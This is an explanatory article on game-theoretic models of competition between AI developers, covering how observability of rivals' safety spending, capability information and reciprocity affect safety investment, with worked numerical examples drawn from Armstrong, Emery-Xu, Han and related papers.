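# Observability of Rivals' Safety Effort and Conditional Commitments in AI Race Models

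## How race models treat safety spending, and what a rival can see

Race models are small mathematical models of competition between developers of advanced AI, usually companies and sometimes countries. Each developer gains by arriving first or staying ahead. Safety spending is the staff, money and computing power a developer devotes to making its systems safer, and it slows the developer down somewhat. A disaster with a powerful enough system would hurt careful developers too, so every developer has a stake in its rivals' safety spending. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use the models to work out why developers might spend too little on safety and what would lead them to spend more.

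A developer may be willing to slow down or spend more on safety only if its rivals do the same. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said roughly this at Davos in January 2026, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes their exchange as its starting point. So it matters whether developers can observe one another's safety spending, and whether each can promise restraint on condition that the others reciprocate.

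### Safety as a collective action problem

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield count an AI system as responsibly developed if most people would consider its risk of harm tolerable and accept the evidence behind that estimate. Meeting this standard takes testing, research and a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project. This costs money and may keep a company from finishing first.

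Drug companies also benefit from getting to market quickly, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, where buyers can seldom judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. Competition can then produce a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and companies that do so can still compete just as fiercely over research and products.

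A set of strategies is an equilibrium when no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The kind of coordination game relevant here has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because each player does best by matching the other's choice. The players' difficulty is reaching the better equilibrium together.

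*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a model built at the RAND Corporation to show that an AI race can be either kind of game. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking at most tasks, gets a prize A, and the other gets a smaller prize B. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to w, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c because of the added danger.

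Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − w)(A − B) and a loss of c. If A is 10, B is 2 and w is one quarter, the gain is 2. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and a coordination game when c is 3. Only the size of the shared danger differs between the two cases.

The difference determines whether trust, which Askell and colleagues define as the probability a player assigns to the other's cooperating, can make caution the better choice. When c is 1, it cannot, because a country certain of its rival's caution would be even surer to gain by accelerating. When c is 3, caution is the better choice once a country thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be cautious. Besides greater trust, Askell and colleagues name four conditions that favour cooperation, all concerning the payoffs: a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss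 for a player who cooperates alone, a smaller gain for the player who exploits that cooperation, and a worse outcome when both defect.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find the same two situations in a model of rival states, and a third in which one state is well ahead and may do best to pause while the other does best to race. Most models in this literature cannot produce that outcome because their two players are identical.

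### What there is to see

Modellers represent safety in different ways, and the representation determines what a rival could observe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so safety is an amount of resources. Roussel and colleagues allow only two safety levels, 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which represents a 15% risk of catastrophe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment with language models as players, uses a repeated game in which a company moves forward one step in a round if it plays safe and one and a half if it does not.

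In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms do not spend on safety. Each firm chooses only how fast to advance, while a safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm chooses only when to stop for good.

In a model with a single yes-or-no choice, a rival's move is the only thing a developer can observe. Outside the models, a developer could observe at least four separate things about its rival.

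Capability (how advanced a rival's AI is) is the easiest of them to observe. Anyone can test a released product, though a developer may keep stronger systems in-house.

Safety spending is harder for a rival to observe because it goes into a system without leaving an obvious outward sign. Askell and colleagues concede that dividing conduct into cooperation and defection is too simple, because companies can invest more or less in safety and can fall short without intending to. They add that if an agreement is vague, there may be no clear point at which a rival would respond.

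A decision to slow down or stop is an event that rivals can respond to. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms observe one another's stopping decisions immediately in the basic version of the model and after a random delay in a later version.

A developer can't directly observe whether its rival is willing to reciprocate and can only infer it from what the rival has said and done. Fudenberg and Koh therefore distinguish transparency, which is how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped, from trust, which is the firm's belief that its rival is the type that would ever stop.

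A company might know to within a few weeks how far a competitor has got, yet have no idea whether the competitor gives 2% or 20% of its computing power to safety. Even if it had read the competitor's safety accounts in full, it might not know what would happen to that budget if the competitor pulled ahead.

### Why one-shot models leave the question out

In much of the early formal work, developers choose once and at the same time. The best-known example, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a static game among any number of teams. In that game, according to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), greater safety is costly and slows a team down. A static model can still vary what the teams know about one another's capabilities before they choose, but it cannot include reactions to a rival's conduct, because nobody has anything left to decide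 once there is conduct to observe. Each developer may predict its rival's safety spending correctly, as equilibrium requires, but a developer that secretly spent less than predicted would meet no response. The modeller therefore cannot ask what difference it would make if the rival found out sooner. Fudenberg and Koh say that the issue of observability does not arise in Armstrong's race.

The same holds for the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Fudenberg and Koh place among the static games, in which firms decide only once. As more firms enter, a fixed pool of industry resources shifts from safety towards speed, and the risk of doom, given that someone reaches AGI, rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the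 market, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This explanation appears in an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work.

Observability enters this model indirectly, through commitment. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, and all of them may end up better off. This result assumes that rivals believe the commitment. It leaves open how they would come to believe it, or how they would respond if they later learned that the company had broken it.

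The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) also holds research shares constant over time. This simplification is reasonable because the paper aims to measure how strong the incentive to race is, but it prevents labs in the model from responding when a rival changes course.

### A worked example with two developers

The following example is this text's own illustration and comes from none of the papers. Two developers choose how much to spend on safety, x_1 and x_2. Developer i earns

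b(x_1 + x_2) − x_i²/2 + g(x_j − x_i).

The first term is the benefit of a safer world, which both developers get regardless of who paid for it. The second is the cost of developer i's own safety spending, which rises faster the more it spends. The last is the competitive penalty for spending more than the rival, or the reward for spending less. Let b be 1 and g be 0.5.

An extra unit of safety spending brings developer i a benefit of b, but costs it x_i directly and a further g because it loses ground to its rival. Its best choice is therefore to spend b − g, or 0.5, whatever the rival does. The joint payoff is largest when each developer spends 2, because each unit benefits both developers and the competitive terms cancel out. A developer that ignored the benefit to its rival but felt no competitive pressure would spend 1. Of the 1.5 shortfall, 1 therefore comes from ignoring the rival's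 benefit and 0.5 from competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* similarly divides the incentive to race into parts, and includes the developers' impatience as another part.

| Developer 1 spends | Developer 2 spends | Payoff to developer 1 | Payoff to developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.125 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 3.125 |

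This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the developers play it once, observing each other's spending does not help them. Even if developer 2 saw developer 1 spend 2 before choosing, it would still spend 0.5 and collect 3.125. A one-sided commitment fails for the same reason. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a rival's caution gives the other firms a reason to be cautious.

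Observation begins to matter when the developers interact repeatedly. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice each period and can base it on what happened before. They weigh future payoffs by a discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff due a period from now. The simplest strategy that uses the future as a threat is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the first breach and never cooperates again.

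Suppose that both developers follow it, with 2 as the agreed level of spending, and that a breach goes unanswered for k periods because the rival does not learn of it sooner. This k is the detection lag. A developer that keeps to the agreement earns 2 in every period, which is worth 2/(1 − d) in total. A developer that breaks it earns 3.125 for k periods and 0.875 in every period after that, which is worth

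[3.125(1 − d^k) + 0.875d^k]/(1 − d).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3.125 − 2.25d^k, and that reduces to

d^k ≥ 0.5.

With d at 0.9, a lag of six periods gives 0.53 and a lag of seven gives 0.48, so the lag can be at most six periods. The threat behind the agreement is believable because the punishment is that both developers spend 0.5, which each would choose anyway once the agreement had ended.

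Economists who study cartels know this condition well. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, derives it for two firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole market instead of half, until the rival notices and a price war wipes out both firms' profits. If T periods pass before the rival can respond, collusion lasts only if the discount factor raised to the power T is at least one half. An agreement on safety would need to sustain the kind of cooperation that antitrust authorities try to prevent in pricing.

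Cooperation is harder to sustain with more players. For three firms, Ivaldi and colleagues put the minimum discount factor at two-thirds, because each firm gives up more by sharing the market. If the lag works as before, a discount factor of 0.9 then allows a lag of up to three periods. Several companies are competing at the frontier of AI, so two-player results may understate how hard it is for them to cooperate.

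Less ambitious agreements can hold even when cheating takes longer to detect. If the two developers agree to spend 1.25 each, halfway between what they would spend alone and what is jointly best, each earns about 1.72 per period and so gains three-quarters of the possible improvement over 0.875. A developer that cheats earns only 2 per period, so the condition falls to d^k ≥ 0.25, and at d = 0.9 the detection lag can be as long as thirteen periods. Developers who cannot watch each other closely may do better with a modest agreement that holds than with the ideal one.

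The discount factor also has to cover the chance that the race ends before any punishment arrives. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse*, each round from the fifth onward is the last with probability 0.2. Even a perfectly patient developer would have a discount factor of 0.8 there, so the lag in the two-developer example could be at most three periods. The repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model likewise allows AGI to arrive in any round and end the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the game is more likely to continue. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, if both sides knew in advance which round would be the last, neither would cooperate in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues add that punishment works only if a country can detect that its rival has stopped cooperating.

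Even quick detection does not remove the need for trust. When d^k exceeds one half, both developers' following grim trigger is an equilibrium, but so is both developers' spending 0.5 forever. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose a developer must choose between these two strategies at the outset, and thinks its rival will follow grim trigger with probability p and race otherwise. Grim trigger is the better choice if p is greater than (1 − d^k)/d^k. At d = 0.9 and a lag of one period, p need only exceed 11%. At a lag of six periods it must exceed 88%, so even when an agreement is just stable in theory, a developer must be very confident that its rival will cooperate.

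The calculation makes detection look more effective than it is in two ways. It assumes that the news is accurate, but real signals are noisy, and under grim trigger a single false alarm ends cooperation permanently. Askell and colleagues note that some readiness to forgive can keep a misreading from setting off a spiral of distrust. The calculation also leaves out a third strategy, which is to keep racing until the rival has visibly slowed down and only then slow down.

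## The case that knowing rivals' capabilities raises risk

Developers may know how far their rivals have got even when they cannot respond to one another's conduct. This knowledge can make a race more dangerous, though one might expect it to calm developers who would otherwise race against an imaginary competitor. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), disaster is least likely when developers know nobody's capability, not even their own. It is often more likely when they know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own than when they know only their own.

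### The model and its three conditions

There are n developers competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk because only the winner's system runs.

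The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Skipping every precaution adds 1 point to a developer's score. That advantage is small if μ is 10, since capabilities then range over 10 points, but if μ is 0.5, a reckless developer can beat any careful rival.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a developer does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

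The developers choose their safety levels at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the developers know. In the table, Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the runner-up, and no safety level can exceed 1. The percentages come from applying the paper's formulas to two developers.

| Each developer knows | Safety level in equilibrium | Risk if e = 1, μ = 2 | Risk if e = 1, μ = 10 | Risk if e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
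|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 1.3% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e (the winner's) | 42% | 9.7% | 67% |

When developers know nothing, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A developer that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount raises this chance by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ equals 1/n, which gives the formula in the first row.

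A developer that knows only its own capability can better judge its chances of winning. A strong developer will probably win, so cutting safety would mostly endanger its own victory. A weak one seldom wins, so it risks little by cutting safety and may gain a lot. With two developers and e = 1, a developer with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The more capable developer still always wins, so the outcome is dangerous only when every developer is weak.

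### Why a close rival pulls safety down

Suppose enmity is 1 and two developers, with capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5, both know these figures. If both chose complete safety, the leader would win by 0.1. But the laggard could win instead by lowering its safety level to just under 0.9. It gets nothing if it loses, so a 10% risk of disaster is worth taking. The leader would then have to cut its own safety slightly to get back in front, and the laggard would have to cut again. Because each small cut changes the winner, both have a reason to keep cutting until the laggard's safety level reaches zero. The leader can then stay in front with a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90% risk of disaster.

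If each developer had known only its own capability, the leader would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 and the risk would have been 20%. If neither had known even its own, both would have chosen complete safety (with μ at 2). Armstrong and colleagues solve for the end point directly because the developers in their model choose only once, but they suggest that real developers might reach it by small steps of this kind.

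When enmity e is lower, safety doesn't fall as far. To overtake a leader with safety level s and a lead of Δ, the laggard has to set its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ from winning. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s from the leader's success. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader settles at Δ/e. For example, if e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2.

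Knowing a rival's capability can also make a race safer. With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 2, a leader with capability 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 if it cannot see its rival's capability. If it sees that the rival has only 0.4, it chooses complete safety, because the rival could not catch up even by dropping every precaution. This knowledge makes the winner safer whenever the rival has less than half the winner's capability, which happens in half of all races. The average risk still rises, from 33% to 42%, because safety cannot go above 1. A lead of 1.9 gives no more safety than a lead of 1, while a very small lead can reduce safety almost to 0.

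The argument for secrecy is strongest when developers differ widely in capability, as they do when μ is 10. Two developers who know only their own capabilities are then in danger only if both are weak, which is rare, whereas two who can see each other's capabilities are in danger whenever they are close in capability, however strong both are. The risk is 9.7% when they can see each other's capabilities and 1.3% when they know only their own.

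With low enmity and a small μ, the order of those two conditions reverses (see the last column of the table). Adding developers also shrinks the differences between conditions. With five developers, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 60% when no developer has any information and 67% in each of the other two conditions, so going from two developers to five raises the risk more than any amount of information does.

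Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to share what they know when both μ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters if developers need to reach an agreement.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an online essay, applies Armstrong's model to spying. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees, yet may have brought the Soviet bomb forward by two to three years. Spying on an AI project would probably reveal its progress to a rival, shrink the leader's lead and increase enmity. All three raise the risk of catastrophe in the model, so the essay concludes that anyone worried about that risk has a reason to help prevent espionage, whichever project they favour.

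In that model, however, a smaller lead is dangerous only if developers know about it. When each knows only its own capability, the size of the gap does not affect anyone's choice. The essay also acknowledges contrary findings in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, a hostile competitor that is far behind may take extreme risks because it has no other chance of winning, so letting it catch up could make it more careful.

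### When luck also decides the race

In Armstrong's model, the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. A 2018 post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, attributes the model's strong incentive to cut safety to this rule. A developer just behind the leader can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety. If its chance of winning rose smoothly as it spent less on safety, it would weigh a small gain against a small loss and might well leave its safety level unchanged. The post adds that ignorance of rivals' capabilities has a similar effect, because a developer that does not know where its rival stands cannot know that one small cut will put it ahead.

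Ignorance is therefore valuable in Armstrong's model partly because nothing else makes the race uncertain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the same game and find that it often removes the advantage of secrecy. Their developers are two states, and a state whose score is higher by L wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mL)).

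The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. At m = 0 the winner is random. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m approaches infinity, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the public-information result approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues found.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions. In the case they plot, with e at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. At m = 6, a race is so decisive that if one of two equally capable states takes every precaution and the other takes none, the one that takes none wins 99.8% of the time.

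The effect of luck on close rivals follows from the payoffs in the model. Two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2/(em), or complete safety if that is above 1. With e at 0.9, they choose complete safety until m is about 2.2. It falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and to 0.11 at m = 20. In Armstrong's version, their safety level would be 0 at any positive level of enmity.

Public information becomes the safer condition as m falls because close rivals who know each other's capabilities soon stop cutting corners. The advantage they gain from it shrinks in proportion to m. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because the weak ones still suspect that they are behind and keep cutting corners.

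At the other extreme, where luck plays no part, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of 49.5% for the plotted case whether capabilities are private or public. At these values, public information adds danger only in races that are highly but not perfectly decisive. With e still at 0.9 and μ at 2, it adds danger even without luck, with a risk of 38% when capabilities are public and 30% when they are private. How much harm information does depends on several quantities, and nobody has measured any of them for AI.

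The two papers agree on one comparison, finding that states that know no capabilities, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. This finding has little practical use, since a developer can hardly avoid learning something about its own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues defend the no-knowledge condition as a description of AI research in their day, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

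Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which fits a race in which several developers run powerful systems. If a state's precautions also protect its rival, it has less reason to take them. When neither state knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner can cause a disaster, unless that level was already high enough to remain at the maximum. Sharing the burden of safety raises the risk regardless of what the states know about capabilities.

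In a summary of the paper for a general audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say there is "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". They point out that leading AI labs were publishing results about their capabilities while investing significantly in safety research. This counts against the extreme form of Armstrong's result, in which close rivals spend almost nothing on safety, but it cannot show whether the labs would have invested more if they had known less about each other.

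Decisiveness may also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It then greatly increased funding and went on to the Trinity test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that revealing capabilities is useful early on, when progress is uncertain, and dangerous near the end. The case for secrecy should therefore grow stronger as developers become surer of how to build the technology, and weaker if a surprise makes them less sure.

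### What a developer in the dark will assume

Under secrecy, a developer in these models does not know its rival's capability, but it does know the probability distribution that capability was drawn from, so its beliefs are right on average. A real developer may not know that distribution. A reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objected that a leader who cannot see its rival's progress cannot know that it is leading, and that it would be cautious to assume the rival is at least as far along.

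Secrecy can lose its benefits if a developer wrongly assumes that it is level with its rival. For example, the developer with a capability of 1.6 would choose a safety level of 0.8 under private information, and 1 if it could see that its rival was at 0.4. If it wrongly believed that the two were level and that both knew it, it would expect a contest without precautions and choose a level close to 0, as it would in the neck-and-neck race that secrecy was supposed to prevent.

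Emery-Xu and colleagues describe something like this in the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own force, and when it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have avoided the race by credibly revealing its true capabilities.

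Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the missile race with two other cases. The Soviet Union demonstrated its real capability by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and set off no such race. These two cases fit the argument that information about a close rival is dangerous, while the missile race fits the objection that ignorance of a distant rival is dangerous too. The cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and mostly describe how fast states armed, saying little about how much safety they gave up.

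An experiment gives some direct evidence that people take more risks when they think they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development, with 338 participants in the main analysis. When both players had just chosen safely, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafe development next by about a quarter.

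This is fairly weak evidence that a developer convinced it is behind will cut corners, whether or not the belief is true. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their planned tests had found nothing. They also did not vary what the players could see, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding a rival's position would make people more careful.

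Information about capability also has uses that neither model includes. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, an online essay, argues that publishing the abilities and limits of existing systems significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even though it may attract more investment to the field. The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu contain only competing developers, so they omit regulators and customers who might demand precautions after learning how capable a system is.

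### Safety levels that nobody sees

Both models are static, so no developer sees a rival's safety level before choosing its own. The three conditions differ only in what developers know about capability. Armstrong's result therefore gives a reason to hide capability but no reason to hide safety spending.

A small change to the game, which neither paper considers, shows how much this can matter. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the leader's advantage is 0.1, and both capabilities are public. In Armstrong's game the winner's safety level is then 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. Now suppose the leader first makes an irrevocable choice of safety level that the laggard can see. If the leader chooses complete safety, the laggard will overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.9, and the risk falls to about 10%. The leader's expected payoff from the laggard's success is about 0.45, compared with 0.2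 from winning the original race, so the leader does better by choosing complete safety and losing.

The improvement happens only if the laggard can see the leader's choice and be sure that the leader will not reverse it once the laggard has moved. It also depends on enmity. At e = 1 the leader gets nothing from a rival's success, so it would cut its safety to 0.1 and keep its lead, as before.

A developer may be unable to show its safety spending without also revealing its capability, and then the effects of disclosing each would have to be weighed against each other. Hiding capability can also be harmful when developers can respond to one another over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can conceal their internal capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its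 rival finds out.

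## The case that developers will reciprocate safe conduct they can see

In a race with many rounds, unlike in the static models, a developer can see whether its rival has been working safely and respond in kind, so safe conduct might last without any authority to enforce it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) worked out in *To regulate or not* when this should happen. Two 2026 experiments turned their model into a game, one played by people and the other by language models.

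### A race in rounds

Two developers must each complete W steps to achieve supremacy in some field of AI, which brings a prize B. In every round, each chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe work costs c and moves a developer forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing extra and moves it forward s > 1 steps. They also sell products along the way, dividing a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. If they finish together, they split the prize.

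A developer that is always unsafe has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. In each round, there is also a chance f that a developer's unsafe work is discovered, and then it sells nothing that round.

Han and colleagues mostly set b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5. If unsafe work is never detected, a developer's earnings per round, excluding the prize and the risk of disaster, are as follows.

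| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe work earns more in any single round, whatever the rival does.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which models a population whose members tend to imitate whoever is earning the most, but occasionally make mistakes or experiment. The method shows which strategies become common without assuming that players calculate their best one.

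Some developers in the population are always safe and some are always unsafe. The rest are copiers, which work safely in the first round and then repeat their rival's previous move, a strategy known as tit for tat. Han and colleagues compare two strategies by asking which earns more in a population split evenly between them, since that one is more likely to take over.

### Copying works when the prize is distant

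If the race has a million steps and the prize is 10,000, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, and only the sales along the way matter.

A copier earns 1 per round against another copier. Against an always-unsafe developer it earns 0.6 in the first round and 2 in each later round, or about 2 on average. If the population is split evenly between the two types, the copier therefore averages about 1.5. An always-unsafe developer earns about 2 per round against either opponent, but a disaster wipes it out with probability r, so its average is about 2(1 − r). The copier does better if r is above about 0.25.

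Always-safe developers prevail only when the risk is much higher. They earn 1 against their own kind and 0.6 against an unsafe rival, an average of 0.8. Unsafe developers earn 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against their own kind. That averages 2.2, or 2.2(1 − r) after allowing for disasters, so always-safe developers win only if r is above 0.64. Copying succeeds at lower risks because an unsafe developer can exploit a copier for only one round.

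If unsafe work sometimes comes to light, both strategies find it easier to prevail. The condition for the copier becomes

r > 1/2 − (b − 2c)/(2b(1 − f²)).

The threshold for always-safe developers falls faster. With the same figures, it drops below the copier's once f reaches about 40%.

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, concludes that reciprocity is an efficient solution when supremacy is far off, even if unsafe development is hard to monitor. The model represents monitoring as the chance f that unsafe work is discovered and the developer loses its sales. A developer that copies its rival doesn't depend on f, because the model lets it know exactly what the rival did in the previous round. Developers may therefore not need anyone else to watch them, provided they can see each other's conduct.

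In a variation on the model, a copier sees its rival's unsafe work in only half of all rounds and assumes safe work in the others. Against an unsafe developer, it would then be safe half the time and earn 1.3 per round instead of 2. The risk needed for copying to prevail rises from 0.25 to 0.45. If the copier never sees unsafe work, it behaves like an always-safe developer, and the threshold is 0.64.

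The model also favours the copier by leaving the risk of disaster out of its payoff against an unsafe rival, even though the copier is itself unsafe in every round but the first. This makes sense if only the winner can suffer a disaster, as in some later versions of the model. If the copier ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 0.5. Han and colleagues' formula gives the same figure when one developer's disaster also destroys its rival's earnings, a scenario closer to what people fear from advanced AI.

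Two safe developers also earn more than two unsafe ones only when the risk, r, is above 0.5. When r is between 0.25 and 0.5, copiers can keep a population safe even though its members would earn more if they all took risks. Han and colleagues say that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range, but they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

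### Copying fails when the prize is near

Now suppose the race has only 100 steps, with the same prize of 10,000. The prize is worth so much per round that sales hardly matter. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and each get half the prize, or 50 per round. Two unsafe developers finish after 67 rounds, so each gets 75 per round, or 75(1 − r) after allowing for disasters. Both developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when r is above one third.

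When a copier meets an unsafe developer, it moves one step in the first round while its rival moves one and a half. From then on they move at the same speed, so the copier stays half a step behind until its rival finishes and takes the whole prize, even though the copier has answered every unsafe move except the last.

The unsafe developer earns 150(1 − r) per round from that race, and 75(1 − r) from a race against its own kind. The copier earns 50 from racing another copier and nothing from racing an unsafe developer. In an evenly split population, copying prevails only if 50 is more than 225(1 − r), which requires r to be above 0.78. Always-safe developers have the same threshold, since they lose the same races. For any speed s, the two boundaries are

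r > 1 − 1/s for safety to be better for both developers, and

r > 1 − 1/(3s) for safety to spread.

In this example, when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would all be better off if they all developed safely, but unsafe development takes over. In a simulation in the earlier paper, always-unsafe development accounts for 81% of long-run behaviour when the risk r is 0.75 and disappears when r is 0.9.

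With more developers, the risk must be higher for safety to spread, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that is never safe and therefore wins. With five developers, the risk must be above 0.94.

Copying fails when the prize is near for much the same reason that the threat of punishment fails when detection is slow, as in the earlier two-developer example, where cooperation held only if d^k was at least one half. In both cases, the cheater gains before the other developer can respond and take the gain away, and here a single round is enough. The result also depends heavily on the rule that the smallest lead wins the whole prize, which drove the race to the bottom in Armstrong and colleagues' model too. If a lead of half a step in 100 made no difference, a copier and its unsafe rival would split the prize and run the same risk of disaster. Copying would then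 prevail whenever r was above one third, which is exactly when safety is better for both. If luck plays a large part in who reaches advanced AI first, reciprocity may survive closer to the finish than Han and colleagues suggest.

Developers' beliefs about how near the prize is matter as much as its actual distance, because those beliefs determine how they weigh the prize against their sales. Han and colleagues warn that announcing that human-level AI is imminent might speed up the race and weaken safety precautions. They think a race for a near prize needs outside rewards and sanctions, and later work with the same model attaches sanctions to voluntary safety pledges.

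### Networks of developers

In Han and colleagues' population, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks, where each one races against and imitates only its neighbours. On a grid, where all developers have the same number of neighbours, the outcome hardly changes. In scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe development becomes rarer across almost the whole range of risks, but it does not disappear when the prize is near.

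Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the best-connected developers, or hubs, permanently safe. When the prize was distant, doing this to the largest hub alone, 0.1% of the population, was enough in most runs to lead all the others to develop safely. When the prize was near, making a small number of hubs permanently safe greatly reduced unsafe development.

These results provide little evidence about reciprocity, because the networks contain only always-safe and always-unsafe developers. Hubs have influence because they take part in more races and so earn more in total, which leads others to imitate them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit of the network almost disappeared. The few companies at the frontier of AI all compete with one another, so they resemble the original population, in which everyone meets everyone,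 more closely than a network with hubs.

### The race as played by people

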